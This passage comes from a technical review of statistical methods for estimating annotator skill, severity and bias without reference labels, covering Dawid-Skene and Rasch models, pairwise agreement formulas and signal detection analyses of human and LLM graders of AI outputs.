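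Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on simulated labels from 50 graders for 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper reports 25 good graders for every bad one, but majority voting would almost never have been wrong with so many good graders, so the ratio was probably 25 bad graders for every good one. In a test with real crowdworkers, who judged whether 160 smiles were genuine, GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78.1% of the images and majority voting agreed with them on 71.9%, a difference of ten images.

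Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine the two traditions. Each grader has separate abilities for "yes" and "no" items, and each item has a difficulty, a discrimination and a probability λ that a grader guesses the right answer:

p = λ(i) + [1 − λ(i)] × logistic(δ(i) × [α(j) − β(i)]),

where the logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. Removing terms one at a time or in combination produced 18 distinct models, including Dawid-Skene. Han and colleagues fitted all of them to the judgements of five dentists on about 4,000 X-rays and to crowdworkers' judgements on whether one sentence follows from another. They then simulated new labels from each fitted model and checked whether the numbers of "yes" votes per grader and per item looked like the real ones. A p-value near zero means they did not.

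| Model, fitted to the dentists' labels | Votes per grader | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.010 |

The Dawid-Skene model predicted too many X-rays with split votes and too few on which the dentists agreed. Han and colleagues count all three models that include difficulty as passing, but at the usual threshold of 0.05 only the one with difficulty alone passes both checks. None of the 18 models reproduced the votes per item in the crowdworkers' data, where the highest p-value was 0.011. Many crowdworkers had each rated only a few items, and more of them were spammers. Estimates of skill from data like these therefore rely on a model that does not fit the labels.

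A model that fits the labels better doesn't necessarily estimate skill better. When Paun and colleagues added item difficulty to the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model, the correlation between its skill estimates and annotators' measured accuracy hardly changed on two datasets and fell from 0.90 to 0.80 on a third. Data collected through a game were too sparse to estimate difficulty at all.

Estimates of item difficulty can also include presentation effects. Suppose the log-odds of a correct choice are α(j) − β(i) + γ × x(i, j), where α(j) is grader j's ability, β(i) is item i's difficulty, γ is the effect of answer order, and x(i, j) is 1 if the grader sees the better answer first and −1 if second. If everyone sees item i in the same order, x depends only on the item, and a model without γ fits equally well by changing the difficulty to β(i) − γ × x(i). If each grader uses only one screen design,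 the design's effect becomes part of that grader's estimated ability. Separating presentation effects from difficulty and ability requires showing the same items to different graders in different presentations, ideally assigned at random, and having each grader work with more than one presentation.

### Skill from pairwise agreement

For a simple task, the calculation that recovers skill without reference labels fits on one line. Suppose half the items are "yes", each grader is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and errors are independent. Graders 1 and 2 then agree at a rate of A12 = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which rearranges to

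(2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1) = 2A12 − 1.

Bonald and Combes call 2p − 1 a grader's reliability, where p is the grader's accuracy. It is 0 for a grader who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect grader. Three graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of that pair's reliabilities, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve grader 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of grader 1's reliability, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Grader 1's reliability is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for graders 2 and 3.

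The square root can also be negative, which gives the mirror-image solution again. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) uses the same three-way formula for automatic labelling rules and likewise recovers the size of each accuracy but not its sign. Bonald and Combes show that the reliabilities have a unique solution if at least three graders do better or worse than chance and the average reliability is positive.

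The estimates are less precise without reference labels. If all three graders label the same 500 items, the standard error of grader 1's estimated accuracy is about 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 points if every item had a correct reference label. Precision also depends on how many items the graders share, because only items that two graders both label count toward their agreement rate. If each grader labels a random tenth of the items, any two graders will share only about 1% of all items.

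Two graders have one agreement rate but two unknown accuracies, so agreement alone cannot identify either accuracy. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) splits the items into two groups with different shares of true "yes" items, for example by an AI model's score. Each group gives three rates: how often grader 1 says yes, how often grader 2 does, and how often both do. The two groups together give six equations for six unknowns, which are two error rates per grader and the share of true "yes" items in each group. Each grader's error rates must be the same in both groups, so the method would fail if, for example, the high-scoring items also carried a badge marking them as likely positives.

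Another option is to add some reference labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to two LLMs that classified code comments and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Labels from two labellers alone cannot determine the model's parameters, so its estimates must depend partly on those starting values and on the built-in bias towards accurate labellers.

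### What happens when graders share a cue

Now suppose that graders 1 and 2 see the same suggested labels and grader 3 sees none. To isolate the effect of dependence, assume the suggestions leave both graders' accuracies unchanged but make more of their errors fall on the same items. Graders 1 and 2 are then both wrong on 5% of items instead of 2%, so their agreement rises from 74% to 80% and the first product rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

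| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The formula overestimates the skill of the graders who share an influence and underestimates that of the grader who worked alone. Nothing in the labels reveals the mistake, because three unknown accuracies can fit the three agreement rates perfectly whether or not the errors are independent. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that high correlation between two labellers is not evidence of accuracy when their errors depend on each other.

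The inferred labels are also less reliable than the model estimates. When graders 1 and 2 say yes and grader 3 says no, yes would be correct 94% of the time if errors were independent. With the shared cue, it is correct only 87% of the time, because the cue influences both yes votes. The model, using its inflated accuracy estimates, puts the probability at 98%.

A shared cue can reverse the ranking of graders. In the earlier team of four, the uncued grader was the most accurate, at 75% against 72.5% for the three cued graders, but the pairwise formula estimates 68% for the uncued grader and 82% for the cued graders.

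### Models of dependence and change

Four graders are enough to test whether errors are independent, because they give six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. If errors are independent, the product for graders 1 and 2 times the product for graders 3 and 4 must equal the product for graders 1 and 3 times the product for graders 2 and 4. Suppose grader 4 also works alone and is 70% accurate. With the cue shared by graders 1 and 2, the two sides are 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.096 and 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077, so the errors are not independent.

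The test does not identify which graders share the influence. The same table of labels would arise if graders 1 and 2 were independent, with accuracies of 95% and 84%, while graders 3 and 4 were each 68% accurate and influenced each other. Adding a fifth, independent grader would show which pair is dependent, if only one pair is.

Jaffe and colleagues extend this test to large groups. Their model places a layer of hidden sources between the true label and the graders. Each grader depends on one source, and graders with the same source make correlated errors. To find the groups, the method compares products of covariances across many sets of four graders and gives each pair a high score when the equality often fails. Using the true labels, they found strongly dependent groups in one set of computer programs that detect mutations in DNA. Their method recovered much of this pattern without those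 labels.

The paper acknowledges that the model is not identifiable in general. If all graders depend on a single source, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether that source is the truth or a misleading suggestion. The test on four graders also detects nothing when three of them share a source, which is why the reversed ranking above passes it. The paper's guarantee for equal-sized groups is vacuous with three or fewer groups. The model also assumes that the true label affects graders only through their source. This assumption fits programs built from the same training data better than people who see a suggestion and then read the item themselves.

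Other extensions also need assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues describe a method by Platanios and colleagues that estimates error rates from agreement among pairs and larger sets of labellers, but it assumes that dependence between labellers is weak, which a persuasive cue would violate. An earlier model by Donmez and colleagues let every pair of labellers interact, but its predictions were no more accurate. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) calls the independence assumption "often overly simplistic" and replaces it with a neural network that has further layers of hidden variables.

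More simply, projects that control their own labelling can record which suggestion each grader saw and apply the pairwise formula only to sets of three graders in which no two saw the same one. In the example above, grouping grader 1 with graders 3 and 4 gives the correct accuracy of 0.90. This is grader 1's accuracy with the suggestion on the screen, and it equals grader 1's unaided skill only because the example holds accuracy constant.

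Graders may also change as they work. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own analysis of tweets labelled by 44 students, easy tweets got more reliable labels than difficult ones once the students had some practice. They describe the work as preliminary, and they measured difficulty partly by how much the students disagreed, so some of the link between difficulty and reliability follows from how they defined difficulty.

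A model can let ability vary with the number of items a grader has completed. But if everyone labels the items in the same order, the model can't distinguish graders getting better from items getting easier. Separating the two requires different graders to label the same item at different points in the sequence, and enough labels per grader to track the change. Even then, a model without reference labels can't distinguish graders who are learning the task from graders who are all picking up the same shortcut, because agreement rises over time in both cases.

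Most models in this section treat labels as right or wrong. For ordinal ratings, *Identifying Annotator Bias* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2020) treats quality as a hidden property of each sentence and fits a separate response curve for each judge, so the model accounts for how severely each judge rates.

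## Rasch models of grader severity, applied to AI outputs

A grader who gives a summary 4 out of 7 when most others give it 5 may just be stricter, not mistaken. Educational testing often accounts for such differences between examiners with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. The model uses the same ratings to estimate both the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each examiner. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to people who rate AI outputs.

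### Terms of the model

Rasch papers use "item" for a rating question, such as "How coherent is this summary?" Here an item is still the output that graders judge. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, k − 1 and k, the model sets the log-odds of the higher one:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(i) − δ(q) − ρ(j) − τ(k).

- θ(i) is the quality of output i.
- δ(q) is the difficulty of question q, which is higher if outputs rarely score well on it.
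- ρ(j) is the severity of grader j.
- τ(k) is the threshold for category k, or how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k.

All four terms are in logits. If the only categories are "no" and "yes", and difficulty and threshold are both 0, a grader of severity 0 says yes to an output of quality 0.5 with log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. A grader of severity 0.7 says yes with log-odds of −0.2, or 45% of the time. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of tests for managers, reports a similar spread among five raters, with severities from −1.01 to −0.33 and a standard error of 0.04 for each.

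A grader's severity lowers the log-odds of a higher rating by the same amount for every output, so it cancels when we compare two outputs that the same grader rated. We can therefore also compare outputs that different people rated, provided the model can place those people's severities on one scale.

On longer scales the thresholds matter too. The probabilities below are for an output of quality 0.5 on a three-point scale.

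| Grader | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0, thresholds −1 and 1 | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Severity 0.7, thresholds −1 and 1 | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| Severity 0, thresholds −2 and 2 | 6% | 77% | 17% |

The last grader shows central tendency, a preference for the middle of the scale. Counting only top ratings would not distinguish this grader from the severe one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each grader a separate set of thresholds and measure central tendency by the standard deviation of those thresholds. Their paper says graders who avoid the ends of the scale have closely spaced thresholds, which would mean a small standard deviation, but it also treats a large standard deviation as a sign of central tendency. The formula supports the second reading, as the table shows.

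Thresholds can also show that a rating scale doesn't work. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the one for "agree", "agree" is never the most likely answer, however good or bad the output. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine LLMs rated social media comments. Their thresholds were out of order on a question about calls for violence, even though the models agreed well on that question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758).

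### Severity is not skill

The standard model has no term for skill. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes all graders are competent and differ only in how readily they pass people. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, make the same criticism and allow graders to differ in discrimination, a slope that multiplies the right-hand side of the equation. When a grader's slope is low, their scores change little with quality.

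Suppose half the outputs are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality −1), and the correct answer is "yes" for the good ones.

| Grader | Severity | Slope | Yes to good outputs | Yes to bad outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Strict | 0.7 | 1 | 57% | 15% | 71% |
| Lenient | −0.7 | 1 | 85% | 43% | 71% |
| Undiscerning | 0 | 0.3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |

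The undiscerning grader and the typical grader both say yes half the time, so the standard model gives both a severity of 0. A project that dismissed graders with extreme severities would lose the strict and lenient graders and keep the one with the worst judgement.

Fit statistics are meant to identify graders who rate erratically. A residual is the observed rating minus the rating the model predicts. The outfit mean square is the average of the squared residuals after each is divided by its predicted variance. The infit mean square is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the predicted variances, which gives less weight to unexpected ratings on very easy or very hard cases. A value of 1 means the grader's ratings are as noisy as the model predicts, and higher values mean they are more erratic.

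How well this works depends on the outputs and the cut-off. If other graders have already fixed the quality of the outputs in the table, the undiscerning grader has an expected infit of 1.37 and a grader who tosses a coin has 1.54. The study of managers' tests accepts values between 0.78 and 1.22, which would exclude both. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) flags graders outside 0.5 to 1.5, so the undiscerning grader would pass and the coin-tosser would only just fail. With clearer outputs, at qualities of 2 and −2, the coin-tosser's infit would be 3.8. A good value doesn't establish skill either, because the model compares each grader with quality estimates that come from the group. A grader who ignores a misleading suggestion that most of the others follow will therefore do badly, as with agreement scores.

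Cong and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for severity does not remove differences in skill. They fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, and separately to ratings by LLMs. The quality estimates from all eight people had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from the seven larger LLMs. With only the experts' ratings, the correlation rose to 0.69. The crowdworkers' ratings probably contained less information about quality, and adjusting for severity cannot supply what is missing. But LLM ratings are not a reference standard, and the experts and LLMs may just have rated by similar criteria.

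### Linkage and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Estimating severity requires linkage between graders. Suppose one grader rates only a first batch of outputs and another rates only a second batch. Adding 1 to the quality of every output in the first batch and 1 to the first grader's severity leaves every rating probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the first grader is harsh or the first batch is poor. Having both graders rate some of the same outputs links them. They can also be linked through a third grader who shares outputs with each of them.

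Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues brought this approach to large-scale annotation with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* reports that they collected labels in 2019 for 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 crowdworkers. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. The model combined the answers into one score on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. In this corpus, a severe annotator is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

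Each annotator labelled 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set that covered the whole range of hatefulness. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group was randomly assigned to four different batches. This linked all annotators in a single network and made sure nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

The estimates of the comments' hatefulness and the annotators' severity both had a reliability of 94%, meaning that most of their variation reflected real differences rather than estimation error. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the model treats the ten questions as equally informative. The correlations between the questions ranged from 0.31 to 0.93, which suggests that they were not.

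Kennedy and colleagues also used fit statistics to remove poor annotators, instead of agreement, which most projects would have used. They argue that two annotators of very different severity should disagree about the same comment, and that annotators should be judged on whether they apply their own standards consistently. The Rasch model does not remove a bias that all annotators share, because that bias shifts the comment's estimated hatefulness and leaves the annotators' relative severities unchanged.

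### A changed ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to human ratings that OpenAI had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen trained graders scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 AI systems, human writers, and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. The graders produced 6,312 ratings in total.

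For the 371 summaries rated by at least two graders, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed ratings, since most graders gave many 7s and few low scores. Skew does lower kappa, but it can't fully explain them, because 22.6% of the paired scores for factual accuracy were more than one point apart.

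Most graders had severities near 0. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe graders, Rater 10, also had widely spaced thresholds for many sources, which suggests central tendency.

The ranking of the AI systems changed with the method:

- By average rating, a model called T5 came first, followed by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries and then one of the same size trained on human feedback.
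- In a model without grader terms, the one trained on human feedback moved up to second.
- In the many-facet model, two models trained on human feedback came out above all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent the systems because some had more lenient graders than others. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and there are several reasons to doubt its new ranking.

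They fitted a separate model to each source, and every fit needs its own zero point. A common choice is to set the graders' average severity to zero. Suppose two sources have the same true quality of 1.0, but their graders have average severities of 0.1 and 0.8. Separate fits would put the sources at 0.9 and 0.2, keeping the unfairness that the adjustment was supposed to remove. Setting the average quality to zero in each fit would be worse, since every source would then have the same average. A fair comparison requires one fit for all sources, or severities held at the same values in every fit.

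A joint fit might have changed the ranking very little. Most graders who rated an article rated all 19 summaries of it, so each source was rated by a similar mix of strict and lenient people, and the raw averages were already fairly well balanced for severity. The model without grader terms also changed the order, so some of the changes in ranking must have come from something other than severity, such as converting ratings clustered near the top of the scale to logits.

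The separate fits also used little data. If each rating covers one summary on all four questions, only about 6% of the summaries had a second grader. That is about 20 shared summaries per source, and linking all 15 graders requires at least 14. With so few links, the severity estimates probably depend on the assumption that everyone received summaries of similar quality. Each grader rated about 22 summaries per source on average, which is little data for estimating a severity and six personal thresholds, especially when low scores are rare.

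Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a model that included the source as a further facet, but they could not estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one source. Raising a source's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Leaving out the source term, fitting all the summaries together and then averaging their estimated quality by source would avoid this problem. Cong and colleagues fitted their 1,600 summaries from 16 systems on a single scale in this way, but did not rank the systems.

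A change in ranking should also be tested against chance. Sunkavalli ranked the LLM essay graders described earlier by their agreement with human scores, then tested whether adjusting for severity changed the order more than chance would. The adjustment reversed the order of some graders, but the largest reversal measured 0.029, below the threshold of 0.107 set by randomly shuffling the data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no comparable test. Their results are good evidence that the people who rated OpenAI's summaries differed in severity, but weak evidence about which summaries were best.

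### Severity under different conditions

Severity need not stay constant. Differential rater functioning is a change in a grader's severity from one condition to another, and there are two common ways to measure it. One is to estimate the grader's severity separately under each condition and compare the results. The other is to fit all the ratings together with an extra term for each combination of grader and condition. For presentation c, the equation becomes

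ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(i) − δ(q) − ρ(j) − τ(k) − π(c) − μ(j, c).

Here π(c) is the average change in severity due to the presentation, and μ(j, c) is how far grader j's change departs from that average, which represents the grader's individual susceptibility.

Researchers have mostly used the method to study the content of items. Sachdeva and Boudol cite a 2022 study in which human annotators labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group the annotators identified with. The targeted group is part of a comment's content, not its presentation, but the calculation is the same for both.

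Sachdeva and Boudol applied the method to presentation as well, using nine LLMs as graders. Each model answered the ten Measuring Hate Speech questions about 70 comments, then answered them again with the question order reversed, so that the question about genocide came first. The researchers fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human annotators, so only the models' severities and thresholds could change.

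Reversing the questions made most of the models more severe, meaning less likely to call a comment hateful. The increase was significant for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5, which scored lowest of the nine models on an index of general capability. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.31 to 1.84 (0.27 to 0.61 logits). A model that had chosen the more hateful of two neighbouring answers half the time would choose it 43% of the time after the smallest shift and 35% after the largest.

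These figures may reflect more than question order. The reversed prompt left the last two questions in place and dropped an example from the question about dehumanisation. It also asked for the answers in the original order, even though most of the questions were reversed. Each model rated each comment only once per order, so there was no repeat of the original order to measure noise. The standard errors may also be too small, because the fit treats a model's ten answers about the same comment as independent.

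Asking the questions one at a time affected some models about as much as the order effects did. MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits less severe, a larger shift than the largest significant order effect and in the opposite direction. The models' severity ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.85.

When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions for LLM essay graders, the graders' severity ranking stayed similar in Portuguese (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56). A severity ranking may therefore apply only to the instructions used to produce it.

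### What a severity term can miss

If each output appears on only one screen, its estimated quality includes the screen's effect, just as estimates of item difficulty do. Fixing the quality values in advance, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, prevents this, but those values, like reference labels, still reflect any presentation effects on the people who produced them.

A single severity term also averages over questions and outputs. If a presentation makes a grader harsher on one question and more lenient by the same amount on another, the average may not change. Sachdeva and Boudol analyzed individual questions and found that severity can differ greatly between them. All nine of their models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were generally less ready to label a comment as calling for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol did not repeat this analysis for the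 reversed order.

A severity term also cannot show that a presentation has made someone a worse judge. A crowded screen might leave a grader's share of "yes" answers unchanged while making it harder to tell good outputs from bad. In the table of four graders above, this would turn the typical grader into the undiscerning one, with no change in severity. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that can represent such a change. An LLM judge rates the same outputs under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own slope and thresholds, but each output's quality is held fixed across all four. The same model could be fitted to a person's ratings under several screen designs.

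Severity models can also account for the order in which a grader sees the outputs. In Mignemi and colleagues' model, the quality of the previous case can change how severely a grader rates the current one, by an amount that differs between graders. For example, a grader who has just read an excellent answer might mark the next one down. The model also lets a grader's discrimination rise or fall during a session, as the grader learns or tires. They demonstrate it on smell tests in which the researchers had recorded the order of the odours. Many labelling projects could use the same approach if they stored the time of each rating.

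### Human graders of AI outputs

*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest human counterpart to Sachdeva and Boudol's study. It applies a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. Asian moderators flagged 39.1% of the conversations and White moderators 28.7%, and the biases varied with the content. These rates show how readily each group flagged conversations, but they don't show which group was more accurate.

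Niu and colleagues also simulated teams of moderators. Diverse teams of 8 to 10 reached a reliability of at least 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. Because the teams differed in both size and diversity, this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. If the smaller teams had five members, adding three more of the same kind would raise reliability from 62% to about 72%.

The reported results compare groups of raters and kinds of content, not ways of presenting the conversations. Neither Cong and colleagues nor Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared presentations. A lack of suitable public data may be part of the reason. Cong and colleagues describe summarisation datasets with repeated ratings and identifiable human raters as extremely limited, and estimating severity separately for each presentation also requires a record of what each rater saw.

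Measuring the effect for individual graders would take a fair amount of labelling. With yes-or-no answers to outputs like those in the table of four graders, a shift of 0.61 logits in one person's severity reaches two standard errors after about 110 judgements under each presentation, and a shift of 0.27 logits after about 560. Averaging over many graders would require far fewer judgements from each person but would not show who was susceptible.

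## Signal detection: separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory separately estimates how well a grader tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, d') and how far the grader leans towards one answer (the criterion, c). It can therefore show whether a presentation has made the grader a worse judge, which a severity term cannot.

### Deriving d' and c

Suppose a grader accepts or rejects AI answers. Accepting a good answer is a hit, and accepting a bad one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is good, and that the grader accepts it if the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. The evidence follows a normal distribution centred on d'/2 for good answers and on −d'/2 for bad ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, which is the equal-variance assumption. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

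H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its inverse, z, turns a proportion back into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Applying z to both equations, then subtracting one from the other or adding them, gives the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models:

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

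The strict grader in the earlier example accepted 70% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. That gives a d' of 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 and a c of 0.38, where a positive c means reluctance to accept. A lenient grader who accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has the same d' but a c of −0.38. Unlike accuracy, d' and c don't depend on how many of the answers are good.

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, warn that percent-correct scores can confuse accuracy with bias. In practice, accuracy and sensitivity often rank people alike. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* re-analysed 32,776 judgements from 14 lie-detection experiments and found that the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. One likely reason is that a moderate bias lowers accuracy only slightly when the two kinds of case are equally common. On such a set,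 the strict grader would score 80%, against 82% with no bias. The distinction between accuracy and sensitivity matters more when the mix of cases is uneven or differs between graders.

The formulas fail for a perfect score because z(100%) is infinite. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses a common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to each count. Each participant there judged ten real and ten AI portraits, so a perfect scorer would get a hit rate of 10.5/11 and a d' of 3.38. With so few items, the correction strongly affects the scores of the best graders.

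### Answer order as a shift in the criterion

The formulas apply to pairwise choice if we treat "the better answer is first" as the signal and "first" as the response. Grader A from the earlier example was right 81.8% of the time when the better answer came first, which is A's hit rate. A was right 62.2% of the time when the better answer came second, so the false-alarm rate is 100 − 62.2 = 37.8%. The z-values are 0.91 and −0.31, a difference of 1.22.

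An annotator choosing between two answers compares two noisy pieces of evidence. The difference between them is centred on d' or −d' and has a standard deviation of √2, so dividing the 1.22 by √2 gives a d' of 0.86. The criterion is −0.30, which means A leans towards the first answer. Without that lean, A would be right 73% of the time in either order, barely more than the 72% A gets when the order is balanced.

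Grader C, who had a stronger pull towards the first answer, has a d' of 0.79 and a lean of 0.87. With balanced order C scored seven points below A, and most of that gap comes from the lean. (The example gave the two graders identical skill in logits, which is why their d' values are close but not equal.)

Some studies omit the division by √2 when calculating d'. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* puts a d' of 1 at about 76% correct in an unbiased choice between two intervals, which matches the formula with the division. Without the division, a d' of 1 would mean 69% correct. Values of d' from different studies can therefore differ by a factor of 1.4 for the same performance.

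### Taking advice as a detection task

A grader who disagrees with a suggested label has to decide whether the suggestion is right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats human oversight as this kind of signal detection problem, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a model. In this model, following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. d' measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and a positive c means that they tend to reject advice whatever its quality.

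If a person alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the model gives the person's accuracy with advice as

p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H.

- In p × a, both are right and the person keeps the answer.
- In p × (1 − a) × (1 − F), the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person rejects the advice.
- In (1 − p) × a × H, the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person follows the advice.

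The formula assumes that people and the AI make their errors independently and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

Berger and colleagues re-analysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest, so most of the items were not AI outputs. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

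The paper plots d' and c for each dataset separately. Putting the pooled rates of 34% and 20% into the formulas gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to take either.

The AI was right in 77% of cases. It correctly contradicted the person in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. By a rough calculation, people alone were therefore right about 69% of the time (77 − 21 + 13).

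| People with advice | d' | c | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 73.5% |
| Same d', no lean | 0.43 | 0 | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| Same d', best possible lean | 0.43 | −1.12 | 91% | 82% | 77.5% |
| Better d', same lean | 1.00 | 0.63 | 45% | 13% | 77% |
| Better d', no lean | 1.00 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 79.5% |

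With the observed d', even the best lean barely beats accepting everything the AI suggests.

Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all 10 datasets, which they attribute in their abstract to people not discriminating well enough between correct and incorrect advice. The pooled rates suggest that bias mattered more. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a d' of 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 for advice, but a c of −0.31 instead of 0.63.

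On the fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following more advice would have helped. On the book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral. Only a large increase in d' (discrimination) would have made advice as good as the other procedure. Adding explanations to the advice had no clear overall effect on d' or c (bias).

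### Skill as protection against wrong advice

In the five studies where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues grouped them as low, mid and high performers by their accuracy without advice. High performers were also more accurate with advice, but the groups showed no systematic difference in d' or c.

If that is right, skilled people do better with advice because they start with more correct answers, not because they are better at spotting wrong advice. If two people have the pooled rates above, one is right 60% of the time alone and the other 80%, and the AI is right 77% of the time, the formula predicts that they will be right 68% and 82% of the time with advice. Wrong advice leads the weaker person to abandon a correct answer in 2.8% of cases and the stronger person in 3.7%, because the stronger person starts with more correct answers.

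The evidence for equal d' is fairly weak. It comes from averages for a few datasets, and the hit and false-alarm rates don't measure advice-taking alone. In one study, endoscopists diagnosed the same lesions again at least two weeks later, this time with advice, and some would have changed their answers anyway. Someone who never reads the advice and is right 75% of the time on each independent attempt will switch to the correct answer after 75% of their wrong answers and to the wrong answer after 25% of their correct ones. From these rates, the formulas would give a d' of 1.35 for this person's ability to judge the advice.

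In four of the ten datasets, different people made the judgments with and without AI advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people accepted the advice. They counted acceptance as zero on any case where everyone without advice agreed with the AI. This lowers both acceptance rates and makes people look more resistant to advice than they were.

### Whether presentation changes only the criterion

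Treating answer order as a shift in the criterion, c, assumes that order does not change sensitivity, d'. Other aspects of presentation may change d'; for example, a crowded screen may lower it, and a suggested label can add information or draw attention away from the item.

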